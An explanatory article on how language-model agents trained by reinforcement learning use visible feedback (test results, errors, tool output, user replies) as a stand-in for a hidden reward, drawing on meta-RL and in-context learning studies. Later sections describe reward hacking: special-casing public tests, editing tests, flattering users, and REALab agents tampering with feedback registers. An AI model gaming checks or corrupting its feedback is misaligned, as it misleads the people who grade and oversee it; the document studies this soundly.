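# Environment Feedback as a Stand-in for Reward in Training Language-Model Agents

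## Where the reward goes during training

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the program to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. AI companies now train language-model agents this way. A language model produces text one small piece, or *token*, at a time, and an agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser. The agent usually has no access to its score while it works, but it does receive feedback from its environment that hints at the score, such as test results, error messages, tool output and a user's replies. It can therefore use this feedback in place of the reward to estimate how the attempt is going.

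The *policy* is the model being trained, seen as a rule that maps the text so far to the next action. An *action* is a stretch of text, often ending in a command, and an *observation* is whatever the environment sends back. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final submission. The *grader* computes the score used in training, and can be a test suite, a second model trained to judge, or a human rater. The *reward* is the score the grader gives the episode or, less often, a single step. The training algorithm, or *optimiser*, uses the reward to adjust the policy's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves.

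The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a grader as a short Python function. It copies the model's code and a set of tests into a temporary folder, runs the tests, and returns 1 if they all pass, or 0 if any fails or time runs out after three seconds. The number goes back to the program that called the function, and the model does not receive it.

Graders also score work outside programming. In the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain report on interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that sell them training environments. One of their examples is a copy of the Airbnb website in which the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city, and the grader checks the final answer. Their account is second-hand, but frontier laboratories publish little about their own environments, and most of the detailed descriptions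 come from smaller teams.

### The update

The optimiser's aim is to raise the average reward of the episodes that the policy produces. The basic method for doing so, the *policy gradient*, moves the weights in this direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with those weights, and $J(\theta)$ for the policy's average reward. $\tau$ is one complete episode, $R(\tau)$ is its reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over episodes that the policy generates. The index $t$ counts turns, $a_t$ is the action at turn $t$, and $h_t$ is the history of every observation and action up to that point. $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, given that history. $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction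 of change in the weights that increases the quantity after it fastest.

For each action in the episode, training computes the change to the model's weights that would make that action more likely after that history, then multiplies the change by the reward. A large reward gives a large change, zero gives none, and a negative reward makes the action less likely.

The formula comes from the probability of a whole episode, which is a product with one factor for each thing the policy wrote and one for each thing the environment sent back. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on the weights, so they drop out of the gradient and only the terms for the policy's actions remain. The reward of a finished episode is a fixed number, so it stays outside the gradient as a multiplier. The policy conditions each action on $h_t$, and the derivation works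 whether or not $h_t$ contains any reward. If the grader scores only the finished work, $h_t$ cannot contain that episode's reward, because the reward does not exist until after the last action.

In practice the multiplier is seldom the raw reward. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model of 72 billion weights to repair bugs in real software. They ran ten episodes on each problem and replaced each reward by an *advantage*, which measures how the episode did against the others in its group:

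$$\hat{A}^{(i)}=\frac{R(\tau^{(i)})-\bar{R}}{\sigma_R+\delta}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose three of the ten attempts succeed and earn 1 while seven fail and earn 0. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each success has an advantage of about 1.5 and each failure about −0.65. If all ten succeed or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal, so the team drops it.

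Every token that the policy wrote in an episode gets the same advantage. A foolish command in a successful episode therefore becomes more likely along with the sensible ones, and only comparing many episodes separates the two. Golubev and colleagues call this a weakness of the method. Their algorithm limits how far one update can shift the probability of any token, but the advantage is still a multiplier in the update. Even so, the training and a preliminary round of fine-tuning together raised the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real bug reports, from 11% to 39%.

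An episode's record also holds text the policy did not write, and the optimiser must leave that text out of the sum. The training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the usual rule as a table of *masks*, in which the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer count towards the update but tool results and retrieved passages do not. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) formalises this with observation tokens that enter the context but receive no probability. An error message therefore affects the update only as part of what the policy had read when it chose its next action.

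### One coding episode, step by step

Golubev and colleagues give an example task involving a bug in DeepChem, a Python library for chemistry. When a user removed one row from a ten-row dataset and then asked for its size, DeepChem still returned ten. The illustrative episode below uses their task, tools and grading, but its individual moves are invented.

The policy starts with a system prompt, a description of its tools and the text of the bug report, or *issue*. It writes and runs a short script that repeats the user's steps. The script prints ten instead of nine, which confirms the bug. The policy searches for the function that stores the altered rows, opens the file and adds a line. When it runs the script again, Python stops with an error because the new line contains a misspelt name. The policy reads the message, corrects the spelling and runs the script a third time, and it prints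 nine. The policy then runs the library's existing tests, which pass, deletes its script and ends the episode with the `submit` command.

The grader starts only then. It adds a test that the policy has never seen, which shortens a dataset by one row and checks that the reported size is nine. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the team subtracts a penalty for long episodes. In the first training stage, the penalty for a 25-turn episode is 0.5, so a correct repair that took that long earns 0.5. The optimiser compares the result with those of the nine other attempts and updates the weights. The policy's next episode begins with a different issue and no record of this one.

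| Stage | What the policy reads | What the grader computes | What the optimiser receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | System prompt, tool descriptions, the issue | Nothing | Nothing |
| Each turn | Its own earlier text and the output of its commands, including test results and errors | Nothing | Nothing |
| After submission | Nothing; the episode is over | 1 or 0 from the hidden test, less any penalty for length | The record of the episode, the mask and the reward, which it turns into an advantage |
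| Next episode | A new issue | Nothing | Nothing |

The system prompt in this set-up tells the policy that a grader exists. It warns that changing the existing tests will cause an error in the system that evaluates the policy's performance, and says that the evaluation will disregard tests that break only because they are out of date. It does not include the content of the hidden test or the score.

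Agent training in 2026 follows the same plan. In the bug-fixing tasks of *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), the agent uses a command line, its only tool, to read and edit code and run tests. An evaluator then runs hidden tests in the same container and returns a pass or a fail. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), finished episodes and their rewards go into a data buffer. The trainer draws on this buffer and sends only updated weights back towards the model. In *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026), separate worker programs run the episodes and compute the rewards, and the trainer works from their logs without running any tools.

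The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* contrasts this with the familiar picture of a dog that sits for a biscuit. The dog tastes the biscuit, but in the standard set-up the model never observes its reward. It acts, the episode ends, and another begins with slightly different weights. The essay compares this to breeding from the dogs that happen to sit. *Utility ≠ Reward* took an early position on a separate dispute about whether a policy could still come to pursue a reward it never observes.

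### What the policy can see instead

Designers of coding tasks commonly split the tests into *public* ones, whose results the policy can read during the episode, and *private* ones, which are used only for grading. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained models on competitive programming problems with this split. The model writes a program, and the system runs it on the public tests. If any test fails, the system adds a report of the results to the conversation and the model tries again, up to three attempts in all. Once the public tests pass or the attempts run out, the system runs the private tests. The reward is 1 if every public and private test passes and −1 if any fails, with a deduction of 0.2 for a reply that contains no valid code.

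They give two reasons for the split. A model that could read the expected outputs of every test might copy them into its next answer, and running the full set each time takes a lot of compute. The episode ends once an answer passes every public test, so every report the policy reads contains at least one failure.

The same experiment uses PPO, an algorithm that trains a second function alongside the policy to keep a running estimate of success. This function reads the history so far and predicts the reward, and the optimiser subtracts the prediction from the reward the episode goes on to earn. The prediction never enters the policy's history, so the policy would have to form any such estimate itself from what it reads.

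What it reads falls into four kinds, which together make up its *visible feedback*:

- **Test results.** The public-test reports of Gehring and colleagues list which cases passed and which failed.
- **Compiler errors**, and their equivalents in languages that need no compiler. In the same experiment, a Python program that breaks the language's grammar produces a syntax error, which goes into the report.
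- **Tool outputs.** A web-design agent trained by Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, can request a written description of the page it has built, with the size of each heading and any element that spills over its box. The description covers what is on the page and passes no judgement on it.
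- **User replies.** The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis describes environments that combine a code editor with the messaging program Slack, so that a message can reach the model halfway through its work and ask for a change to a feature.

Published examples of user replies are scarcer than those of other kinds of feedback, though Barber and Denain report growing interest in training on conversations of several turns. Any feedback that carries information about a reward the policy cannot see is a *surrogate* for that reward. Surrogates vary greatly in quality. In the *RLEF* set-up, a failed public test guarantees a reward of −1 unless the next attempt fixes the failure, but a policy can infer little about its reward from a list of heading sizes without some knowledge of design.

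Designers choose how good to make the surrogate, and Choubey and colleagues treat this choice as the main decision in setting up their episodes. Their agent can call an automatic checker at any point. The checker applies a changing selection of the grader's measurements, with relaxed pass marks. The hidden grader applies all the measurements that agreed well enough with expert designers, with pass marks set for each task, and adds the verdicts of other AI models. It runs on a separate service that the agent cannot reach. The team tracks the gap between visible and hidden scores on the measurements common to both, since a widening gap would mean that the policy was fitting the checker. On the kinds of task used in training, the gap reached 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team attributes this to the checker being visible throughout training, and proposes changing its selection more often.

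### When the score is in view

A designer can include the reward in the policy's inputs, which is called *explicit reward observation* here. Some work in meta-reinforcement learning (training over many tasks so that the policy learns to adapt from recent experience) does this. Language-model agents sometimes get nearly the same information without anyone labelling it a reward. Barber and Denain describe coding tasks in which the repository comes with a failing test suite and the grader runs those tests. An agent that can run the same suite effectively knows its score before it submits. When Gehring and colleagues drew the feedback from the private tests after training, the models solved more problems.

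In one family of tasks in the web-design experiment, the agent improves a page over several rounds, and the system accepts a round's edits only if the hidden score rises. If rejected edits disappear from the page, an agent that rereads the page can tell whether its last round raised the score, so it gets one bit of information about the hidden reward per round from an ordinary file.

Most training falls between these cases and one in which the agent sees nothing related to its reward. The history $h_t$ doesn't contain the reward, but it contains observations that correlate with it, and the update reinforces whatever the policy did after reading them in high-scoring episodes. This raises the question of what training teaches the agent to do with those observations. A policy might learn to treat a failing test as information about the code and repair the code, or it might learn to make the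 failure message go away by any edit that works. Training rewards both behaviors equally wherever the grader cannot distinguish them.

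## Agents that receive reward as an input

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to use evidence of its own success, and the clearest demonstrations come from small neural networks that receive the reward as an input. Two concurrent papers, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), trained such networks on large families of related tasks. The networks could then adapt to a new task from the same family without changing their weights, which is the aim of meta-reinforcement learning.

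### A network that remembers its rewards

Both groups used a *recurrent network*, which carries a list of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next. In the version of Duan and colleagues, a single step works as follows:

$$m_t=f_\theta(m_{t-1},\,s_t,\,a_{t-1},\,r_{t-1},\,d_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid m_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, $a_{t-1}$ is its last action, $r_{t-1}$ is the reward for that action, and $d_{t-1}$ is a flag that marks the end of an episode. The function $f_\theta$ combines these with the old memory $m_{t-1}$ to produce the new memory $m_t$, and the policy $\pi_\theta$ uses $m_t$ to choose the next action.

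The agent gets several episodes on each task, and Duan and colleagues call the whole series a *trial*. The memory carries over from one episode to the next within a trial, but the agent begins the next trial, on a different task, with a blank memory. The optimiser raises the total reward of the trial, averaged over tasks:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{HT}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

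$M$ is a task drawn at random, $\tau$ is everything that happens in one trial on it, and the trial has $H$ episodes of $T$ steps. The discount $\gamma$, 0.99 in these experiments, makes later rewards count slightly less. Because the sum runs over the whole trial, an agent can gain by giving up some reward in its first episode to find out what works in the later ones. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the method by contrasting two speeds of learning. The optimiser changes the weights slowly, over many tasks, while the memory changes at every step within one task.

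Duan and colleagues tested the design in randomly generated mazes, which the agent saw as a stream of images. The agent earned 1 for reaching a target and lost 0.04 for each step. It had two episodes in each maze, with the target in the same place both times. On 1,000 new mazes, successful routes averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied widely, and even this agent sometimes searched for the target again in the second episode instead of going straight back to it.

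An agent in a maze can see the target as well as collect the reward, so maze results don't separate the effects of the two. A *multi-armed bandit* isolates the effect of reward because the agent observes nothing else. It is a set of levers, or *arms*, each of which gives a reward with its own unknown probability. With five arms and 100 pulls, random pulling earned 49.9 on average and the trained network earned 78.7. The Gittins index, a hand-designed method that is optimal for a close relative of this problem, earned 78.3. On the hardest version, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index earned 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained a network of the same design to copy the Gittins index, it matched that method's performance, so the gap came from the reinforcement learning and not from what the network could represent.

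### Why the reward has to be an input

Wang and colleagues removed reward from the network's inputs, leaving only the last action and the pull number. Performance fell to chance on every bandit task, including the easiest, in which one arm gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%.

Probability theory explains the result. Let $P(M)$ be the probability of each possible bandit $M$ before the first pull. After a history $h_t$ of actions and rewards, Bayes' rule gives

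$$P(M\mid h_t)\;\propto\;P(M)\prod_{k<t}P(r_k\mid a_k,M)$$

Each payout shifts the agent's probabilities towards the bandits that make that payout likely. Without rewards, the history contains only the agent's own actions, which carry no information about the bandit, so the probabilities are the same after 100 pulls as at the start. No amount of training can fix this, because past rewards affect the policy only through its weights, which are the same for every bandit.

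*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes the general case, in which the agent cannot observe which task it is in. It therefore doesn't fully know which actions earn reward, and needs samples of the reward to find out. The full history of observations, actions and rewards contains everything the agent needs to compute the probabilities above, so a network with memory can, in principle, learn the best possible policy for its family of tasks.

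An agent needs reward as an input only when nothing else identifies the task. In a bandit problem, if a lamp lit up above the better arm, a network could learn to choose the lit arm without reading its payouts. Similarly, a coding agent can infer from the text of a bug report what the hidden test will probably check before it starts work.

In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to accept a low reward for the information it carried. The bandit had eleven arms and the agent had five pulls. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1, and the position of the good arm changed from task to task. The eleventh arm's reward indicated which arm was the good one, with 0.1 for the first arm, 0.2 for the second, and so on up to 1 for the tenth. Pulling the eleventh arm first yields 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for one of the others, but the agent can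 then collect 5 on each of its four remaining pulls, for an average total of 20.55. Searching the ten arms one by one would average 11. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and then went straight to the good one.

### A bandit whose arms swap

Matthew Botvinick, who worked with Wang and colleagues, uses a two-armed bandit to show the difference that reading the reward makes. At first the left arm is better. If a policy has no input, training can only adjust its probability of pulling left, and after enough payouts that probability is close to 1. If someone then freezes the weights and swaps the arms, the policy keeps pulling left indefinitely. Further training would correct it, but slowly, because a policy that hardly ever pulls right hardly ever collects the payouts that would make pulling right more likely.

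A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input can be trained on many sequences in which a bandit's two arms swap payoffs without warning. When the payoffs swap after training, the network pulls the losing arm a few more times and then changes to the other, even though its weights are frozen.

The number of failures that justifies a change follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that the better arm pays out on 80% of pulls and the worse arm on 20%, and that there was a 1% chance of a swap just before the failures began. A failure on the left arm has a probability of 0.8 if the arms have swapped and 0.2 if they have not. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds of a swap by four, and after $n$ failures in a row the odds are

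$$\frac{P(\text{swap}\mid n\text{ failures})}{P(\text{no swap}\mid n\text{ failures})}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{n}=\frac{4^{n}}{99}$$

| Failures in a row | Probability of a swap | Average payout, left arm | Average payout, right arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 39% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 72% | 0.37 | 0.63 |

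The right arm becomes the better choice after the fourth failure. This remains true if the arms can also swap before any later pull, again with a 1% chance, because the probability that the left arm is now the worse one rises to 46% after three failures and 77% after four.

The number of failures that should prompt a switch differs between families of tasks. If the chance of a swap is one in a thousand, the same formula gives five failures. If instead the arms pay out 60% and 40% of the time, each failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so it takes twelve. If the better arm always pays and the worse arm never does, one failure is enough. The policy gradient favours policies that behave roughly this way because they earn more reward across the training tasks, so nobody has to program the calculation into the network.

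In an experiment of this kind by Wang and colleagues, the payout probabilities of two arms changed slowly in some tasks and quickly in others, and the agent could tell which only from its rewards. The agent did better than three standard methods, including a learning rule with a fixed learning rate tuned for these tasks. The team then fitted the same rule to the agent's choices, letting the learning rate vary. The fitted rate was higher in the tasks that changed quickly, which means the agent gave recent payouts more weight when older ones went out of date sooner.

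They also adapted a test that the psychologist Harry Harlow gave to monkeys in 1949. The agent chose repeatedly between the same two pictures, one of which always gave a reward of 1 and the other a reward of −1. With pictures it had never seen in training, a successful agent chose at random the first time and correctly from then on, as the calculation for a perfectly reliable arm suggests. Only 43% of the training runs produced such an agent, even with the best network and settings.

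All these agents track their success and act on it with fixed weights. Researchers disagree about whether that amounts to wanting reward.

### When the reward is missing on a new task

Sometimes a designer can measure the reward in the laboratory but not after deployment. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot chef whose maker equips a few test kitchens with expensive sensors. These detect scratched counters, water damage and broken furniture, and the maker computes the reward from their readings. Customers' homes have no such sensors, so the robot must adapt to a new kitchen without any reward. In this line of research, the optimiser uses the reward to train the policy, but the policy never receives it as an input, even during training.

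A policy in this position "may learn to maximize reward by maximizing its correlates", as Beck and colleagues put it. A recurrent network needs no special design for this, provided that something else it reads correlates with the reward. Methods that adapt by changing the weights on each new task need more work, because they normally multiply each change by the reward. A method called No-Reward Meta-Learning (NoRML) puts a learned function in its place:

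$$w'=w+c+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_\theta(s,a,s')\,\nabla_{w}\log\pi_{w}(a\mid s)\right]$$

Here $w$ stands for the policy's starting weights, $w'$ for its weights after adapting, and $\alpha$ for the size of the change. The term $c$ is a learned shift that leaves the starting weights free to specialise in exploration. The rest is the policy gradient with $A_\theta$ in place of the reward. $A_\theta$ takes the situation $s$ before an action, the action $a$, and the situation $s'$ after it, and returns a number for how good the action was. During training, the optimiser uses real rewards to adjust $A_\theta$ until the weight changes it produces lead to high-scoring behaviour. On a new task, the agent has only $A_\theta$ to learn from. For example, a wheeled robot with one dragging wheel drifts to one side whenever it tries to drive straight. If drifting went with low reward in training, $A_\theta$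 can mark the actions that cause the drift as bad.

The approach works only if the agent can tell the tasks apart without reward. In practice, the goal stays the same across tasks and only the effects of actions vary. *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such tasks, with a hidden parameter governing how each new environment responds. A bandit without visible payouts would remain unsolvable because nothing the agent observes correlates with reward. A learned stand-in is also only as reliable as its correlation with reward. If drifting were no longer associated with low reward in a new environment, nothing the agent could observe would correct $A_\theta$.

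*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines *unsupervised* meta-reinforcement learning as a setting in which the agent trains without task rewards and first receives them on the new task. According to Beck and colleagues, one way to prepare the agent is to train it on a varied set of invented rewards, in the hope that the real one will resemble some of them.

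| Set-up | Does the optimiser use the task's reward? | Does the policy read the reward on a new task? |
|---|---|---|
| RL² and *Learning to reinforcement learn* | Yes | Yes |
| Meta-reinforcement learning without rewards at test time | Yes | No |
| Unsupervised meta-reinforcement learning | No | Yes |
| Typical language-model agent | Yes | No |

A typical language-model agent is set up like the robot chef, with test results and error messages as the correlates. The comparison is imperfect because the robot has the same goal in every kitchen, while a coding agent gets a new goal with each bug report. But the coding agent has a written description of its goal, so it does not need the reward to find out what the task is. It can use the feedback to judge its progress.

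### Language models shown a score in their prompt

A language model can also adapt within a prompt without any change to its weights, since the text so far serves as its memory. Several teams have tested whether an ordinary pretrained model uses a score when the prompt includes one.

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt the same problem repeatedly. After each attempt, their program added the answer and its score, labeled "Reward", to the prompt. In the main version, they alternated between instructing the model to try something different from all its earlier answers and instructing it to give the best answer it could, based on the highest-scoring ones. In a second version, the model chose between the two instructions itself.

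One of the tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 100 problems, with 50 attempts at each. It solved 90% of them at least once in the main version and 84% in the second. Fifty independent attempts, with a program checking every answer, solved 49%. Self-Refine and Reflexion, two established methods in which the model criticises its earlier attempts in words, solved 47% and 44%.

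GPT-4.1 generated the scores in this task itself, using a separate prompt to rate from 0 to 3 how likely the numbers left after each step were to reach 24. The model therefore received no outside information about success, and the gain came from showing it its own judgements next to its earlier attempts. GPT-4.1 was also the judge in a writing task, where the model had to write four connected paragraphs, each ending with a given sentence. The results won 59% of automatic comparisons against Reflexion and 86% against Self-Refine.

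Only the third task, the text game ScienceWorld, had a score from outside the model. The player carries out school science experiments, such as finding the surface with the most friction, and earns points for completing parts of them. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, received these points in its prompt and outperformed the other methods by about 20% after enough attempts.

To test whether the scores mattered, Song and colleagues set them all to zero in one variant. In another, they removed the scores and told the model only to keep trying something different. Performance dropped without real scores, and the model told only to try different answers did significantly worse, so variety alone does not explain the gain. The best results all came from versions that had both the scores and an instruction about how to use them. None of the variants inverted or shuffled the scores, which would have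 shown whether the model followed the scores even when they were wrong.

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had already tested false feedback in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, on models that are now well out of date. In one of their five tasks, the model sorted bank customers' questions into 77 categories. It never saw the correct category. After each answer, it read a sentence saying whether the answer was right or wrong, then moved on to a different question. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, improved from 6.2% to 72.2% over the experiment.

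When Monea and colleagues removed or inverted the feedback, almost all of the improvement disappeared. Inverting only a tenth of it did little harm. They also replaced the category names with meaningless labels, so the model could not guess from them, and again found no improvement without feedback. This suggests that the models were using the feedback and not simply picking up the style of the questions.

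The 72.2% figure depended partly on a program that discarded every wrong answer and put a random tenth of the right ones into each new prompt. The model was therefore reading a list of correct examples, much as it would in ordinary prompting, although it had to find those examples by guessing. When the prompt contained every past answer, right and wrong, the models failed to learn effectively. They did learn from a random sample of right and wrong answers, but less well than from right answers alone.

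Song and colleagues kept the failures in the prompt and still saw improvement. Their model was stronger than the older models and worked on one problem at a time. In the Game of 24, it also wrote out its steps before answering, whereas the older models had to answer directly with a category. Monea and colleagues suggested that models may learn from mistakes only when they reason about them explicitly. No experiment has tested these differences separately, so the reason for the conflicting results is still unknown.

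Neither study changed any weights, so neither can show what reinforcement learning does to a language model. The models could already use a score, an ability that might have come from pretraining on human text, which is full of marks, ratings and corrections, or from later training that the experiments did not examine. Both teams also prompted the models to use the feedback. Monea and colleagues told their models to aim for positive feedback, and Song and colleagues labelled the number as a reward and told the model to build on its highest-scoring answers. A model that raises its score under these conditions may be following instructions, so the improvement is not evidence that it would look for a score nobody had mentioned.

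Both teams also gave the network its reward directly as an input, which designers of agent training seldom do. The 2016 networks started from random weights, so they must have learned to use reward during training. A pretrained language model starts with some of that ability, so measuring what reinforcement learning adds would require giving the model the same feedback, both true and false, before and after training.

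## Feedback as evidence about an unseen score

A failed test is evidence about a coding agent's eventual score, much as a payout is evidence about which arm of a bandit is better. The strength of this evidence depends on how often good programs fail the test and how often bad ones pass it. Probability theory quantifies this and also shows how an agent's own behaviour can make a signal uninformative.

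### What makes feedback a surrogate

Let $R$ be the reward that the grader would give the work as it stands, $h$ the history the policy has read so far, and $o$ the next piece of visible feedback. The feedback is a surrogate for the reward if its probability depends on the reward, which means that

$$P(o\mid R=r,\,h)\neq P(o\mid R=r',\,h)$$

for at least one message $o$ and two rewards $r$ and $r'$ that are both still possible. Anyone who knows these probabilities can revise an estimate of the reward by Bayes' rule:

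$$P(R=r\mid o,h)=\frac{P(o\mid R=r,h)\,P(R=r\mid h)}{\sum_{r'}P(o\mid R=r',h)\,P(R=r'\mid h)}$$

*Mutual information* measures how good a surrogate is on average. It starts from *entropy*, the uncertainty about the reward, which for a fixed history is $H(R)=-\sum_r P(r)\log_2 P(r)$. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The mutual information is the average amount of uncertainty that the feedback removes:

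$$I(R;o)=H(R)-\sum_{o}P(o)\,H(R\mid o)$$

The information that the feedback provides about the true score $R$ is zero exactly when the two are independent, and it is at most $H(R)$, the amount that observing the score itself would provide.

The definition concerns only whether feedback is evidence about the reward, not how a policy uses it. A policy may read an excellent surrogate and ignore it, or use it for some purpose other than increasing the reward. The definition also doesn't require encouraging messages to go with high rewards. A faulty test program that printed "fail" for every correct answer and "pass" for every wrong one would be as informative as a perfect one, but only to a reader who knew about the fault.

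### A worked example

Suppose a program has a 0.4 chance of passing the private tests. Correct programs always pass the public tests, and wrong ones pass them a quarter of the time. A pass then has a probability of $0.4+0.6\times0.25=0.55$, and after seeing one the agent's estimate should be

$$P(R=1\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.4}{0.55}\approx0.73$$

A failure lowers the estimate to 0, because no correct program fails the test. The uncertainty is 0.97 bits before the test, 0 bits after a failure, and 0.85 bits after a pass. A pass has probability 0.55, so the test removes $0.97-0.55\times0.85\approx0.51$ bits on average, about half of what the true score would remove.

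Everything here turns on how often a wrong program passes.

| Chance that a wrong program passes | Estimate after a pass | Information about the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.51 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.28 bits |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 bits |

More tests help if they catch different mistakes. If a second batch let through a quarter of wrong programs, whether or not those programs passed the first, passing both would raise the estimate to 0.91. Running the first batch again on an unchanged program would add no evidence, and a batch that checks nearly the same cases would add little.

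The bottom row of the table describes an agent that *special-cases* the public tests. Its program recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, whatever it does with other inputs. Wrong programs now always pass, so a pass leaves the estimate at 0.4. The message is therefore no longer a surrogate, even though the test program and the wording of its message have not changed.

The quality of a surrogate therefore depends on the policy as well as the tests. Someone who measured the 0.73 on honest programs and applied it to special-cased ones would greatly overstate the chance of success. The agent can judge better because its history contains the code it wrote, from which it could work out that the pass is not evidence of success. This is why the definition conditions on $h$. Training also changes the policy, so a figure that held early in a run can be wrong later.

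### How feedback differs from the score

Feedback is useful for more than the information it gives about the score. The table compares the four kinds of visible feedback with a final reward that a designer chose to show the policy.

| | Timing | Accuracy | Content | Can the agent influence it? | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | After the last action | Exact, as a record of the score | A number | Through its work, or by interfering with the grader | The grader |
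| Test results | During the attempt | Depends on how well the tests match the private ones | The cases that failed, sometimes with expected outputs | Yes, by special-casing or by editing the tests | The task's designer, the project's programmers or the agent |
| Compiler errors | During the attempt | Strong evidence of failure; their absence is weak evidence of success | The place and type of the fault | A little, by deleting the code that causes them | The compiler |
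| Tool outputs | During the attempt | Varies, and often needs interpretation | The state of a file, page or program | Yes, by choosing what to inspect or altering it | The tool |
| User replies | Between turns | Varies with what the user knows and notices | Wishes, corrections, approval | Yes, by persuasion or flattery | A person, or a model playing one |

Timing can matter more than accuracy. In the example above, suppose the agent writes a new program, with the same 0.4 chance of being correct, whenever the first fails the public tests. This happens 45% of the time, so the overall chance of success is $0.4+0.45\times0.4=0.58$. An exact score would raise it to 0.64 if it arrived before the second attempt, but would leave it at 0.4 if it arrived only after submission. The public tests give about half of the information in the exact score, yet yield three quarters of the possible gain, provided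 that their results come in time. A late score can still help on a later attempt if the policy's history carries over, as it did for the bandit networks.

Feedback can also help locate a fault. A reward of 0 for a 512-line program conveys at most one bit and doesn't show which line is wrong. If each line is equally likely to contain the fault, finding it takes nine bits, all of which an error message with a line number can supply. The message may therefore reveal far more than the score about how to repair the program, even if it reveals less about what the final score will be.

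Compiler feedback is also much stronger evidence of failure than of success. A program that does not compile will fail the private tests unless the agent fixes it. But if nine in ten wrong programs compile, a clean compilation raises the estimated chance of passing only from 0.40 to 0.43. User replies are not conclusive in either direction, because a user may praise an answer that contains a mistake or reject a correct one because the request was unclear.

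An agent can also produce its own feedback by writing tests, like the script that reproduced the DeepChem bug. Such a test checks the program against the agent's understanding of the task, so if the agent has misread the bug report, the test will usually contain the same mistake as the program and pass. Suppose half of the wrong programs come from misreadings and half from slips in the code, and the agent's tests catch only the slips. Half of the wrong programs then pass, as in the 0.57 row of the earlier table. Self-written tests are still worth running, because executing a program reveals behaviour that the agent may not have foreseen. Tests by someone who knows what the task's author wanted can catch both kinds of mistake.

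### Feedback that the agent can change

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the reward an agent observes always equals the true reward. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, dropped this assumption and built a simulated world in which agents can interfere with their own feedback. They separate the true reward, which defines success and serves only to evaluate the agent, from the feedback the agent learns from. A feedback provider computes a correct value $D_{t+1}$, and the agent receives

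$$\tilde D_{t+1}=c(S_{t+1},K_t,D_{t+1})$$

where $S_{t+1}$ is the state of the world, $K_t$ is any question the agent has put to the provider, and $c$ is the *corruption function*. The agent's actions change the state, so they can change what $c$ does to the feedback.

In the simulation, the feedback passes through physical objects called *registers*. One kind is a pair of blocks whose distance apart along one axis represents a number. An agent can push the blocks or carry them away. As *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) explains, moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every reading after that.

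That paper trained three agents on a task with small apples worth 1 and large apples worth 10 behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. The first agent learned from a register that held its latest reward. It ignored the apples and went straight to the registers and carried them around, because moving a block changed the reading by far more than an apple did. The second learned to imitate a demonstrator whose actions appeared in the register, and it gathered apples without tampering. The third chose each action to maximise advice about how valuable that action was. It gathered apples until its route brought it next to a register, then picked the register up, because a single action was now enough to raise the reading.

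All three agents could corrupt their feedback, so the opportunity alone does not explain the difference. The learning rule mattered because the first and third agents' training favoured actions that raised the reading, while the second agent's favoured actions that matched the demonstrator's.

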